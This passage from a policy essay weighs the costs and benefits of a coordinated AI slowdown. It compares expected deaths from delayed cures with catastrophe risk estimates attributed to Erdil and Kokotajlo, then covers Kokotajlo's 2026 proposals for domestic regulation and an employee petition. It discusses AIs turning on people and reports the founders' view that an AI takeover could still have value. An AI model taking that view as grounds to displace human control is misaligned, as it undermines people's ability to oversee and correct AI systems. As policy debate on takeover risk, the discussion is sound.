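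Doubts about a fast takeoff don't settle the matter either. Erdil gives a 10% chance of a tenfold speed-up in software progress within a decade. If half of such cases ended in catastrophe, the risk would be 5%, or 400 million expected deaths, which is more than the 300 million lives lost to the delay. But the delay would have to remove about three-quarters of that risk to save as many lives as it lost, and Erdil would probably put the share of cases that end in catastrophe much lower.

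Kokotajlo's figures clearly favor the delay. If p is 50% and q is 15%, the expected loss is 4 billion lives without the delay and about 1.5 billion with it. The 50% is based on his "more likely than not", which refers to AIs turning on people and may not mean that everybody dies. Even if p is 25%, the expected loss is lower with the delay.

The table may also overstate the harm from the delay. In Plan A, AIs as good as the best human experts are at work by the mid-2030s, so many of the cures would arrive about five years late instead of ten. The number of lives lost would then fall to about 150 million. A total shutdown would not provide these AIs, so the founders' argument from cures is much stronger against it.

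The founders might reject the last row for a different reason. They write that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should presumably also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. On that view, a future in which AIs take over from people could still have value, so the takeover would count as a loss of fewer than 100 billion lives. But the founders offer no way to check beforehand whether an AI is morally similar to humans, and AI companies would need time to develop a way to do so.

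### Rules at home and the calls of 2026

Kokotajlo has changed his mind about part of the plan. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that he regretted a story in which almost nothing important happens until the US and China make their deal. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. People who worry about China say America can't act until China does. Kokotajlo thinks there is already demand for rules at home, and that a working American system would make a deal easier to reach. He also argues that Chinese companies build largely on American progress, so slowing America would slow them too. The roughly seven-month gap between Chinese and American models fits this last claim, though the claim would weaken if Chinese laboratories came to lead in some areas.

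He suggests first steps that are more modest than a treaty. A government could require AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. It could also track chips, protect employees who report dangers and hire more people who understand AI. The limit on research compute is aimed most directly at a software intelligence explosion, and anyone who believes, as Erdil does, that compute is the bottleneck should expect it to work well. It would also push companies toward deploying AI throughout the economy, which is what Mechanize's founders want.

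In the summer of 2026, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He found this very encouraging because until recently the companies had basically said they would race.

In essays from the previous autumn, the Mechanize founders had already responded to one common reason for wanting a delay, the hope of keeping human labor relevant for as long as possible. They called this hope "understandable but ultimately misguided".
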